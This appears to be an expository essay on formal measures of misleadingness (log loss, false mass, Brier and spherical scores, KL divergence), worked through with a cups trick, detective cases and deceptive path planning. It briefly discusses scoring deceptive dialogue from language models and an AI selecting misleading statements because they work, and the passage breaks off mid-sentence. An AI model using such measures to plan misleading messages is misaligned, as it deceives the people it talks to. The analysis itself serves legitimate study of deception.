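# Measures of how far an observer's belief has moved toward falsehood

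## What it takes to say that a belief has moved toward falsehood

A measure of misleadingness is a number for how far a message or other observable action has moved someone's beliefs away from the truth. Philosophers use such measures to decide which human and animal signals count as deceptive. Economists make related comparisons in game theory, and computer scientists have built them into programs that plan routes or hold conversations. These measures use degrees rather than a simpler yes-or-no test because people seldom go from believing a truth to believing a falsehood in one step. People more often grow a little surer of something false or a little less sure of something true, and they may learn a truth along the way. Whether such a mixed change counts as a move toward falsehood depends on how one sets up the comparison.

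### States, beliefs and three cups

Probability theory starts from a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, called states. Exactly one of them, the true state, is actual. A proposition is a set of states, and it is true if it contains the true state. An observer's belief gives each state a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of its states' probabilities. The belief before a message is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior.

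Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three opaque cups. Suppose the ball is under cup 2, and the observer has no idea where it is. The performer, who knows, can stay silent, say "not cup 3", make a gesture that points the observer toward cup 1, or tell the whole truth.

| What the performer does | Cup 1 | Cup 2 (true) | Cup 3 |
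|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Says "not cup 3" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Makes the misleading gesture | 7/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Tells the whole truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bayes' rule produces these posteriors. The observer needs a prior P(s) for each state s and an idea of the performer's policy, π(m | s), the probability of message m in state s. The posterior is then

P(s | m) = π(m | s) P(s) / Σ π(m | s′) P(s′),

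where the sum runs over all the states s′. Say the observer expects the gesture with probability 7/9 when the ball is under cup 1, with probability 2/9 when it is under cup 2, and never when it is under cup 3. Multiplying by the prior of 1/3 gives 7/27, 2/27 and 0. These add up to 9/27, and dividing by that total gives (7/9, 2/9, 0). Only the ratios between the states matter. Silence changes nothing because the observer expects it equally often wherever the ball is. (Fallis and Lewis get the 7/9 and 2/9 from a different story, about an imaginary species whose females signal their type to males and sometimes send the signal of another type.)

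### How a planner forecasts the observer's belief

The π in Bayes' rule is the policy the observer thinks the performer follows, which may differ from the performer's actual policy. An observer who takes every gesture at face value and one who expects tricks will reach different beliefs. Determining what a message does to a belief therefore requires an observer model, an account of how this observer updates. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception on this ground. One can recognise a lie by comparing the accepted meaning of the words with what the speaker believes, but recognising deception also requires a model of how the audience interprets the words.

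An agent with a model of the observer can plan over the observer's beliefs much as it plans over positions on a map. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) do this by including both the agent's physical state and the observer's current belief in the planning state, and letting the reward depend on both. In their running example, robbers head for one of three banks while the police try to guess which. For each time step at the target, the robbers receive a reward of 10 if the police guess the wrong bank and −10 if they guess the right one. If the robbers know how the police update their belief, finding the best deceptive route is an ordinary planning problem on the enlarged state space. If they know the update rule but cannot see the current belief, they plan with a probability distribution over it. If they are unsure of the rule, they plan for the worst case among the candidates.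 *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) notes that work in this line typically assumes the deceiver knows the observer's inference model. Even then, the calculation may use a proxy for the observer's belief, such as the differences in the estimated value of actions used by an observer model described in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026).

Interactive POMDPs cover the case where the observer also has beliefs about the planner. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that cannot see the state directly and acts on a belief about it. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) define that belief over pairs of a physical state and a model of the other agent, which may include the other's own beliefs. They keep the nesting finite by building it up in levels. A level-0 belief concerns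 only physical states, a level-1 belief concerns physical states and level-0 models of the other agent, and each higher level is built the same way. To update its belief, an agent works out what the other probably did, what it probably saw, and how it revised its belief in response. The framework rules out "mind control", meaning that an agent can change another's belief only by changing something the other observes. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) call the number of levels an agent can handle its depth of mentalising. An agent one level deeper than its partner can simulate the partner's updates and choose its actions accordingly, while the partner cannot accurately infer its intentions.

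The planner scores a forecast of the observer's belief, not the belief itself, so an error in the observer model becomes an error in the score.

### Misleading someone and deceiving them

Philosophers traditionally define deception without probabilities. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this definition as standard: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The measures replace the false belief with a shift in probabilities and leave out the intention.

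Fallis and Lewis use a poker example to argue that a shift in probabilities is enough for deception. A bluffer's big bet may not convince an opponent that the bluffer holds strong cards, but it can raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold. If deception required outright belief, this successful bluff would not count. The gesture over the cups raises the same difficulty. It leaves the observer with a probability of 7/9 that the ball is under cup 1, and anyone who holds the traditional view must first decide whether that amounts to believing it is there. Fallis and Lewis, like Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies signalling, require only that the observer's probabilities end up further from the truth.

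A probability scale does not separate ignorance from false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing that it is Riga, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and many philosophers hold that someone who merely keeps another person ignorant has not deceived them. If an observer who was rightly sure of cup 2 moves to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the probability of the true state falls from 1 to 1/3, though the observer now believes nothing false. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would accept this result, since they count it as deception to make someone lose a true belief or to prevent them from gaining one.

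A measure that leaves out intention doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. If Steffi sincerely but wrongly tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, his belief moves exactly as far as it would have if she had lied. Many philosophers therefore use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent, and keep "deceive" for the intended cases. A firefly presumably has no intentions about anyone's beliefs, so researchers who study animal signals generally ask whether the sender benefits. Fallis and Lewis accept this criterion, provided that the benefit explains why the signal continues to be sent. In one of their games, a signal lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/2 to 1/3 and gives the sender a payoff of 4, when an uninformative signal would have given 12. They decline to call the signal deceptive on those facts alone, because it may be sent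 only by accident.

The measures, then, score misleading. To get from there to deceiving one has to add either intention or a benefit to the sender. Harm to the observer is a further matter again: people tell white lies for the listener's good, and Sobel gives harm its own name, damage. (Sobel's formal definition of a "deceptive" message compares beliefs only, which puts it closer to what philosophers mean by misleading.)

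### Truth, baseline and distance

To quantify how far an observer's belief has moved toward falsehood, one must decide what counts as the truth, which belief to compare the observer's belief with, and how to measure the gap.

In the cups example, the truth is the location of the ball. In other cases it is harder to identify. In the robbery example, the relevant truth is where the planner is heading. If the performer has misremembered which cup holds the ball, the observer's belief can move toward what the performer believes and away from where the ball is, so the score depends on which of the two is used as the truth. A measure that doesn't use the truth counts any change of belief. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, compare a measure of this kind, which they call deceptive regret, with their own measure,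 belief misalignment. Both use the sum of absolute differences over a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a house for sale has a garage. Deceptive regret adds up how far the listener's belief moves at each turn. Belief misalignment is the belief's distance from the true features after the dialogue minus its distance before, averaged over the speaker's turns. If "the ball is under this cup" is treated as a feature of each cup, the whole truth has a deceptive regret of 4/3 and the misleading gesture has 8/9, so honesty scores as more deceptive. Belief misalignment ranks them correctly, with −4/3 for the whole truth and +2/9 for the gesture.

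The measures differ most in their choice of baseline. Sobel explains why one is needed. If every belief short of certainty in the truth were evidence of deception, almost every message would count as deceptive; if only a belief that gave the truth no probability were evidence, almost none would. The natural baseline is the prior, and by that standard "not cup 3" is progress, since the probability of cup 2, the true one, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Sobel instead compares the message with what the sender could have said. On his definition, a message is deceptive if the belief it induces is a mixture of two others: the belief that some other available message would have induced, and a belief that gives the true state no probability. The belief (1/2, 1/2, 0) is an equal mixture of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so "not cup 3" is deceptive whenever the performer could have named the cup. Silence is then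 deceptive for the same reason. If the performer could not have named the cup, "not cup 3" is no longer deceptive. A third possible baseline is the belief that a specified truthful policy would have produced. If that policy only requires the performer to rule out cup 3, the baseline is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and "not cup 3" meets it exactly.

Log loss, a common measure of distance from the truth, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true state. At the start of the trick it is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero for an observer who is certain of the truth and grows without limit as the probability of the truth approaches zero. Unlike log loss, the Brier score also depends on how the observer spreads the remaining probability over the false states, because it sums the squared differences between each state's probability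 and its truth value, 1 or 0. If the second state is true, the beliefs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3, 0) have the same log loss, but their Brier scores are 0.67 and 0.89.

Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief mathematically, have not agreed on which of these is right. Fallis and Lewis show that the gesture is misleading whichever is right, even though it correctly eliminates cup 3. They compare the observer's beliefs before and after the gesture with an intermediate belief, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The belief after the gesture, (7/9, 2/9, 0), is less accurate than the intermediate one because it puts less probability on the truth and at least as much on each falsehood. The intermediate belief is no more accurate than the even prior because, on every measure yet proposed, concentrating the false probability on one cup either makes no difference or reduces accuracy. The gesture therefore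 leaves the observer less accurate than if there had been no gesture.

Log loss compares a belief with a fact. To compare two beliefs one can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) [ln p(s) − ln q(s)],

which is the average, under p, of the difference between the two log probabilities (states to which p gives zero contribute nothing). With p as the belief after "not cup 3" and q as the prior, each of the two surviving cups contributes ½ ln(3/2), for a total of about 0.41 nats. With the two swapped the divergence is infinite, because the second belief now gives no chance to a cup that has probability 1/3 under the first. Anyone who uses KL divergence therefore has to say which belief comes first. If p puts all its probability on the true state, D(p‖q) reduces to the log loss of q.

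Four measures combine these choices differently. Probability lost by the true state is the drop in that state's probability from prior to posterior, which can also be expressed as a rise in log loss. False mass is the total probability that the observer places on the false propositions in a stated list, so it depends on which propositions are listed. For example, the message "not cup 3" raises the probability of "cup 1" but lowers that of "cup 1 or cup 3". The log-odds shift is the change in the logarithm of the ratio of the true state's probability to that of one chosen rival. Divergence from the truthful-policy posterior is the KL divergence between the belief that a specified truthful policy would have produced and the observer's current belief, so computing it requires first deciding what an honest agent would have said.

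## Probability lost by the true state

The simplest of the four measures needs only one number from the observer's belief, the probability of the true state, and a message misleads if it lowers that number. If s* is the true state, the rise in log loss that a message m produces is

ln P(s*) − ln P(s* | m).

| What the performer does | Probability of cup 2 (true) | Log loss | Change from silence |
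|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1/3 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Says "not cup 3" | 1/2 | 0.693 | −0.405 |
| Makes the misleading gesture | 2/9 | 1.504 | +0.405 |
| Tells the whole truth | 1 | 0 | −1.099 |

The difference between the two probabilities and the rise in log loss always give the same direction for a change, but they can differ on how large one change is relative to another. "Not cup 3" adds 1/6 to the probability of cup 2, and the gesture subtracts 1/9. In log loss the two changes are equal and opposite, because one multiplies the probability by 3/2 and the other by 2/3. The contrast is greater when probabilities are small. A fall of 0.1 raises log loss by 0.12 nats if the probability starts at 0.9, but by 2.40 nats if it starts at 0.11.

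By Bayes' rule, the rise in log loss equals ln [P(m) / π(m | s*)], where P(m) is the overall probability the observer gave to receiving the message. So a message misleads exactly when the observer thinks it less likely in the true state than on average. The observer gave the gesture a probability of 1/3 overall but only 2/9 if the ball was under cup 2, so log loss rose by ln (3/2), or 0.405.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains the logarithm with a guessing game. If you are trying to guess a number from 1 to 1024, each question that halves the candidates doubles your probability for the right one and gives you one bit of information, or 0.693 nats. Log loss is the information you would still gain on learning the answer. After "not cup 3", the observer's log loss is exactly one bit.

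Log loss is also the KL divergence from certainty in the truth to the observer's belief, because false states contribute nothing to the sum. The reverse divergence is infinite for every observer who is less than certain of the truth, so it does not distinguish slightly misled observers from badly misled ones.

### Skyrms's second clause

Skyrms proposed a broader definition in his 2010 book *Signals*. As Fallis and Lewis quote it, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it, or if it raises the probability of any other state. The two clauses are equivalent when there are only two states, since whatever probability one state loses the other gains. With three or more states, a signal can raise the probability of a false state without lowering that of the true one.

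Suppose state 1 is true and some evidence moves the observer's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misleading under the second clause, because state 2 has gained. If further evidence moves the probabilities back, that is also misleading, because state 3 has gained. Fallis and Lewis call this very strange, though not a contradiction. They then replace the second step with a move to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is still misleading because state 3 rises from 1/5 to 1/4. Yet the two steps together raise the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower both false ones, which no one would call misleading.

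Two pieces of evidence can each mislead on their own and still help when combined. Usually the second no longer misleads someone who already has the first, but here it still does. Log loss measures the same moves more sensibly. It falls from 1.099 to 0.916 and then to 0.693, so neither step is misleading by this measure. Only the return to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would have been misleading.

The second clause also goes wrong when someone merely rules out a cup. If you turn over cup 3 yourself and find nothing, your probability for each of the other two rises to 1/2. One of those two is empty, so by the second clause, looking has misled you. The same happens whenever evidence eliminates one false state and leaves at least one other possible. Fallis and Lewis reply that the false state's probability has risen only in proportion to the true one's, and that knowing one place where the ball is not is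 progress.

This matters for Skyrms's argument against Immanuel Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms offered as a counterexample a signalling game in which every signal is deceptive by his definition. All the signals in that game work by eliminating false states. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (Fallis, 2015) argues that the receiver ends up less well informed than she could have been, but that no one has misled her. Sobel's definition, which compares a message with what else the sender could have said, could still count such signals as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward consequence that some firefly mimicry no longer counts as deceptive under their own correction.

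Choosing the falsehoods better is a difficult way to rescue the clause, because any evidence that leaves something uncertain misleads about some hypothesis (Pruss 2019). If E is a true piece of evidence and H is a false hypothesis that E leaves open, the conjunction "E and H" is false, but learning E makes it more probable, because E was previously in doubt and now is not. Pruss (2021) makes a similar point about outright belief. Everyone rationally believes some falsehoods, and someone who learns a truth will typically come to believe its conjunction with one of them. Since every truth is misleading in this trivial sense, a message isn't misleading overall merely because it strengthens belief in some falsehood.

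Dropping the second clause leaves the first, which is the condition for a rise in log loss. Fallis and Lewis point out that this would fit Skyrms's approach, since he already uses KL divergence to measure the distance between beliefs. They do not adopt it, because they leave the choice of accuracy measure open.

### Can a true statement raise log loss?

Schwarz observes that if only the true state's probability counts, updating on a true proposition never makes a belief less accurate, because the update divides the true state's probability by the proposition's prior probability, which is at most 1. By this measure, no true statement can mislead a credulous observer, who takes messages at their literal meaning. The gesture over the cups has no literal meaning, and it can mislead only because the observer treats it as evidence of where the ball is.

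But this safety depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose the observer thinks the performer glances last at the cup with the ball with probability 3/5, and at each of the other two with probability 1/5. The ball is under cup 2, but the performer glanced last at cup 1 and truthfully says so. The observer's belief about the ball moves to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), and log loss rises from 1.099 to 1.609.

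The combinations of ball and glance can also be counted as nine separate states. The true combination had a prior probability of 1/15 and now has 1/5, so log loss falls from 2.708 to 1.609. The statement informed the observer about the whole situation even though it misled them about the ball. To catch misleading truths, this measure therefore has to score the belief on the question that matters, here the location of the ball. If the score covers everything the observer might learn, a gain on a side issue can hide a loss on the main one.

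### Speakers who do not know the truth

A planner often has to choose its words without knowing which state is true, so it can calculate only the expected rise in log loss, not the actual rise. In a January 2026 post listed on the *Deception* index page of the discussion forum LessWrong, Mariven proposes to define deception this way, as misinformation in expectation.

Mariven starts from a different definition: a speaker deceives if, on the speaker's own model of the listener, the statement moves the listener's belief further from the speaker's. Let a be the speaker's belief, b(s) the listener's present probability for state s, and b(s | m) the probability after the message. The change in KL divergence is

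Σ a(s) [ln a(s) − ln b(s | m)] − Σ a(s) [ln a(s) − ln b(s)] = Σ a(s) [ln b(s) − ln b(s | m)].

The terms in ln a(s) cancel, leaving the rise in log loss that would occur if s were true, averaged over the states and weighted by the speaker's probabilities. If the speaker is also unsure what the listener thinks, the average is taken over the listener's possible beliefs too. This leads to Mariven's second definition, that a speaker deceives by making a statement that they expect will leave the listener more surprised to learn the truth.

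Suppose the performer is 90% sure that the ball is under cup 2 and thinks it is otherwise under cup 1. The gesture raises the observer's expected log loss from 1.099 to 1.379, so it is deceptive. If the performer is only 60% sure, the gesture lowers the expected log loss slightly, to 1.003. It still favours the less likely cup, but it also rules out cup 3, which now reduces the expected loss by more than favouring cup 1 increases it. The gesture raises the expected loss only if the performer is more than about 68% sure of cup 2.

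The two definitions give different results when the listener knows something the speaker does not. Mariven's example is a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient has no special reason to believe. The cardiologist's belief will therefore move away from the patient's, so the first definition counts an honest description of symptoms as deceptive. The second does not, because the patient expects the diagnosis to be right.

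Suppose both people begin with a probability of 1/3 on each of three possible conditions. After the description, the cardiologist will put 0.9 on one condition and 0.05 on each of the others, and the patient expects the favoured condition to be correct nine times in ten. The divergence of the cardiologist's belief from the patient's rises from 0 to 0.934 nats, while the cardiologist's expected log loss falls from 1.099 to 0.394.

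The cancellation above assumed that the listener's belief after the message is the same whichever state is true. But the cardiologist's belief will depend on the patient's actual condition, because the symptoms depend on it. A planner that talks to experts, or to anyone else who can check, must therefore forecast the listener's belief separately for each state, or it will treat telling them what they need to know as deception.

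Taking the expectation under the speaker's beliefs also separates honest mistakes from attempts to mislead. A performer who wrongly believes that the ball is under cup 1, and says so, expects to inform the observer. A performer who has the same mistaken belief but names cup 2 as a trick expects to mislead, even though the observer ends up with the truth. Only the second performer counts as deceptive, which matches how people usually judge the two cases.

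The definition classifies these cases without referring to intention. Mariven regards this as an advantage, since an AI system might select misleading statements simply because they work, without anything one could call an intent to mislead. The drawback is that the definition also covers side effects that a speaker foresees and regrets. Under this definition, a witness who answers a question truthfully but expects the jury to draw the wrong conclusion would be deceiving the jury.

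Choosing log loss over the plain difference matters more here than it did for an informed speaker. When the performer is 60% sure of cup 2 and 40% sure of cup 1, making the observer certain of cup 2 maximises the expected probability that the observer gives the true state, at 0.60. Sharing the performer's actual uncertainty gives only 0.52, so the plain difference favours overstatement. Log loss favours sharing the uncertainty, which has an expected loss of 0.673, while certainty of cup 2 has an infinite expected loss because the ball may be under cup 1.

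The infinite penalty is a problem in itself, because a performer who is 99.9% sure of cup 2 and simply says "cup 2" to a completely trusting observer also produces an infinite expected loss, and so counts as deceptive. The economist Reinhard Selten similarly objected that log loss, when used to score forecasts, treats giving zero probability to a very unlikely event as unforgivable. McCutcheon defends the severity because someone who gives an actual event no chance at all would take and lose any number of bets against it. He adds that the penalty is mild for anyone who allows a little doubt, since even an event given a one-in-a-trillion chance produces a loss of only about 40 bits, or 28 nats, if it happens. If the trusting observer keeps a one-in-a-trillion chance for cup 1, the performer's statement has an expected loss of about 0.03 nats, far less than silence would. Whether a confident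 statement counts as deceptive can therefore depend on whether the observer model allows complete certainty.

### Indifference to how the false probability is spread

If the ball is under cup 2, a gesture that moves the observer's belief from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) leaves log loss unchanged and so scores zero. Yet the observer, who had no favourite before, now thinks cup 1 is twice as likely as cup 2. With a hundred cups and an even prior, a performer could make the observer 99% sure of one empty cup while leaving the true cup at 1%, and the score would still be zero.

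McCutcheon thinks that this indifference is correct. He builds on a theorem about proper scoring rules, which are measures of inaccuracy on which people expect the best score from the probabilities they actually hold. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that, with three or more states, log loss is the only proper rule that is a differentiable function of the true state's probability alone, apart from a constant multiple. To see why, let f(x) be the score when the true state had probability x. Someone with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ who announces q₁, q₂ and q₃ expects a score of

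p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃).

For honesty to be best, moving a tiny amount of probability from one state to another must make no difference at q = p. This requires p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂) = p₃ f′(p₃). Since this must hold for all probabilities, x f′(x) is constant, and f(x) is a multiple of ln x. McCutcheon proves the result without assuming that f is differentiable.

McCutcheon uses an example to argue that a measure should depend only on the true state's probability, which the theorem does not establish. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's probabilities for them are (7/10, 1/10, 1/5) and Beatrice's are (7/10, 3/20, 3/20). They agree about the coin, but Amy gives the die a 1/3 chance of landing six and Beatrice gives it 1/2. The coin lands heads. A measure that gives better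 scores when false probability is spread more evenly, such as the Brier score, rates Beatrice as more accurate. Amy can fairly object to being rated lower for her beliefs about a die that nobody rolled.

The philosopher James Joyce defended a principle with the opposite result, though he later treated it as optional. He argued that if two different beliefs are equally inaccurate, the belief halfway between them must be more accurate than either. With cup 2 true, (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3) are mirror images and should be equally inaccurate. The belief halfway between them is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the gesture is misleading on Joyce's principle. His reason was that it is bad to expose a belief to a random change that is as likely to move it away from the truth as toward it. McCutcheon agrees when the change affects the probability of the true state, but sees no risk when that probability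 stays fixed and only the probabilities of the false states vary.

Another argument for log loss supports indifference less than it first appears to. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2016), Lewis and Fallis imagine a detective who suspects Tom, Dick and Harry with probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Tom did it. Evidence then clears Harry and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, giving (1/4, 3/4, 0). Log loss improves from 1.946 to 1.386, as it seems it should, whereas the Brier score gets worse. But Lewis and Fallis show that another proper measure, the spherical rule, also improves with every such elimination. That rule divides the true state's probability by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities and subtracts the result from 1. It is not indifferent, because its score worsens from 0.423 to 0.553 when belief moves from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)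 to (2/3, 1/3, 0), even though the true state's probability stays at 1/3. One can therefore count every such elimination as progress and still object to the gesture.

Not everyone accepts the detective case either. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park calls the conclusions that Fallis and Lewis draw from such principles somewhat hasty. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn objects that their argument ignores the possibility that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. Clearing a suspect who was close to the truth might then shift probability to one who was far from it.

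In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) develops this objection using the number of planets in the solar system. Two people may both be 90% sure that there are eight, while one puts the remaining 10% on seven planets and the other puts it on only one. Both have a log loss of 0.105, but the first seems closer to the truth. Schoenfield argues that how evenly someone spreads probability over certain falsehoods can also matter. Drawing on earlier mathematical results, she concludes that both closeness to the truth and evenness matter in practice to people who do not yet know what decisions they will face.

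Much of the disagreement is about what the measure is for. The gesture that leads to (2/3, 1/3, 0) raises the observer's probability that the ball is under cup 1, given that it is not under cup 2, from 1/2 to 1. The ball is under cup 2, so by McCutcheon's reasoning this change is as irrelevant to accuracy as Amy's opinion of the unrolled die. That is a reasonable way to grade a forecaster once the result is known, but the observer at the cups doesn't know the result and will choose cup 1.

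## Probability placed on false propositions

Log loss looks only at the truth, whereas false mass adds up the probabilities of the false propositions on a list, and a message misleads if it raises this total. The simplest list has one proposition for each of the mutually exclusive states. All but one are false, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the false mass is

1 − P(s*),

where s* is again the true state. In the cups example it is 2/3 under silence, 1/2 after "not cup 3", 7/9 after the misleading gesture and 0 after the whole truth.

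With this list, false mass ranks beliefs the same way as log loss, since both get worse whenever the true state's probability falls. They differ in scale, because false mass cannot exceed 1 and log loss can.

Formal epistemologists have studied a related measure, the absolute-value score, which adds up the gaps between each state's probability and its truth value. It is twice the false mass, because any probability not on the true state is on the false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives one reason for rejecting it. Someone who gives three states a probability of 1/3 each scores 4/3 whichever is true. Someone who gives all three a probability of 0, though one of them must be true, always gets a lower, and so better, score of 1. That matters little here, because an observer who follows Bayes' rule has probabilities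 that add up to 1. A more relevant problem is that false mass over exclusive states falls by as much as the true state's probability rises, so it also favours overstatement when the speaker is unsure.

### Choosing the list

False mass and log loss can disagree when the propositions on the list overlap. Suppose a house has a garage, a sound roof and a dry cellar. A buyer gives a probability of 0.8 to a sound roof and a dry cellar but no garage, and 0.19 to a garage but a bad roof and a damp cellar. The remaining 0.01 is divided equally among three cases: everything is fine, only the roof is bad, or only the cellar is damp. The seller then truthfully says that there is a garage.

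| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is fine (the true state) | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| "No garage" | 0.800 | 0 |
| "Bad roof" | 0.193 | 0.967 |
| "Damp cellar" | 0.193 | 0.967 |
| False mass over these three falsehoods | 1.187 | 1.933 |

The probabilities come from an abstract example in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, where Dunn calls the change "a bad trade". Log loss over the eight possible combinations improves from 5.70 to 4.09, but the buyer now has false beliefs about two features instead of one. So a true statement can raise the probability an observer places on false propositions, even when the observer takes it literally.

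If each false proposition X on the list has a weight λ(X), the weighted false mass is

Σ P(s) W(s),

where W(s) is the total weight of the listed falsehoods that would be true in state s. Choosing a list therefore amounts to deciding how bad it is to believe in each false state. In the example, a house that lacks only a garage has W = 1, and one with a bad roof and a damp cellar has W = 2. The seller's statement moved most of the buyer's probability from the first to the second. Belief misalignment, the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues use for dialogue, is built on a sum of this kind.

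Listing every proposition does not avoid the choice. With n states, each false state belongs to 2^(n−2) false propositions, so the false mass over the complete list is 2^(n−2) [1 − P(s*)], which gives the original ranking again. Oddie's *What Accuracy Could Not Be* shows that James Joyce was wrong to suggest that counting every proposition would reflect closeness to the truth. On Joyce's suggestion, Kepler, who thought the earth's orbit was an ellipse, would have believed more truths than Copernicus, who thought it was a circle. But suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy. Leaving aside the contradiction, there are fifteen propositions about whether it will be hot and whether it will rain. Someone certain that it will be hot and dry is wrong about eight of them, and so is someone certain that it will be cold and dry.

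Which falsehoods go on a shorter list depends on how one describes the facts. In another of Dunn's examples, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to rain with wind, the true outcome, and 0.3 to each of the other three combinations. She then rules out weather with neither, which leaves 1/7 for the truth and 3/7 each for rain alone and wind alone. If the listed falsehoods are "no rain" and "no wind", her false mass falls from 1.2 to 0.86. But the same four combinations can also be described by whether it will rain and whether rain and wind will go together, meaning both or neither. The falsehoods are then "no rain" and "only one of the two", and her false mass rises from 1.2 to 1.29.

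Dunn proposes basing the weights on the interests of the believer or of whoever is doing the scoring. That is reasonable for a forecast, but in a rule against misleading people it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of propositions. For example, if the list is long and every item has equal weight, a speaker can offset a lie with true trivia.

### The Brier score and the cleared suspect

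If F is the false mass over exclusive states, the Brier score is

F² + Σ P(s)²,

where the sum runs over the false states. With two false states, this is 1.5F² if they share the false mass equally and 2F² if one of them has it all. Concentrating the false mass can therefore outweigh a reduction in it.

In the detective case of Lewis and Fallis, the Brier score worsens even though the total probability on the innocent suspects falls. Clearing Harry moves the probabilities of Tom (the culprit), Dick and Harry from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0). The probability on innocent suspects falls from 6/7 to 3/4, but it is now all on Dick, and the Brier score worsens from 1.5 × 36/49, or 1.102, to 2 × 9/16, or 1.125. If misleading someone means worsening their Brier score, a witness who gives Harry a genuine alibi has misled the detective. With three suspects, two of them innocent and equally suspected,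 clearing one of the innocent suspects worsens the score whenever the culprit's initial probability is below about 0.155.

The result looks stranger in a longer investigation. Suppose there are ten innocent suspects, and the detective thinks each of them is three times as likely as the culprit to be guilty. The score gets worse each time the detective clears one of the first nine, then drops to zero when the detective clears the tenth.

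Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, the medium thought to carry light. It left open both the false theory that the earth drags the ether along and the truth, that there is no ether. If a scientist had started with probabilities of 0.04 for no ether and 0.48 for each of the two ether theories, this result would have worsened their Brier score from 1.38 to about 1.70.

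Lewis and colleagues answer a possible objection, that this scientist ends up more than 90% sure of a falsehood, with a milder case in which studies rule out the MMR vaccine as a cause of autism. The scientist starts with a probability of 0.45 that autism has other environmental causes (the truth), 0.50 that it has no environmental causes, and 0.05 that the vaccine causes it. They report that the Brier score worsens from 0.555 to 0.562, but the second figure is a rounding error. The correct final score is 0.554, a slight improvement. Their point still holds, because starting from probabilities of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.03 does worsen the score, though only by about 0.001.

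Lewis and Fallis regard Harry's alibi as neutral between Tom and Dick because it multiplies both probabilities by 7/4. Park replies that one could look at the differences instead. Tom gains 3/28 and Dick gains 9/28, so by this standard the alibi favours Dick, and a worse score is no longer surprising. Park shows that the Brier score never worsens if the true state gains at least as much probability as every other state. Let P and P′ be the old and new probabilities, and δ(s) the gain for state s, which is negative for a loss. The score improves by

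[δ(s*) − Σ P(s) δ(s)] + [δ(s*) − Σ P′(s) δ(s)].

Each sum is an average of the gains, so it cannot exceed the largest gain, which is δ(s*). The spherical rule handles the detective case well but fails this test. If the first state is true and belief moves from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the first two states each gain 0.05, but the spherical score worsens from 0.047 to 0.051.

Park also gives a case in which comparing ratios seems wrong. An observer has a ticket for a lottery that will go ahead only if a card drawn from a deck is a heart. The card is a heart and the ticket will win, but the observer learns only that the card is not black. If the ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning once the lottery goes ahead, the probability of the truth rises from 1/400 to 1/200, while the probability of a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Park doubts that this is clearly progress. The Brier score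 worsens from 1.369 to 1.485, but if the ticket's chance is 1 in 2, the score improves from 1.094 to 0.875.

Park's reply weakens the objection to the Brier score, but it doesn't show that the alibi misleads. His principle covers only cases where the truth gains at least as much probability as any falsehood, and Tom's probability rises by less than Dick's. Measuring gains as differences also fits awkwardly with Bayes' rule. Evidence that only rules out a state multiplies the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so they gain equally only if they started equal. Park proves that when they do, as with "Not cup 3", every strictly proper rule (one that allows no ties for the best expected score) counts the change as progress.

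Dunn accepts that clearing Harry made the detective less accurate, because it left too much probability on one falsehood. He says the threshold for too much depends on which proper score is used, and he does not choose one.

### When the logarithmic and spherical rules face the same problem

Log loss and the spherical rule avoid this problem in the forms defined earlier, which score the exclusive states as a whole. But philosophers also use versions that score each proposition separately and add up the results. For the logarithmic rule, the sum over the exclusive states is

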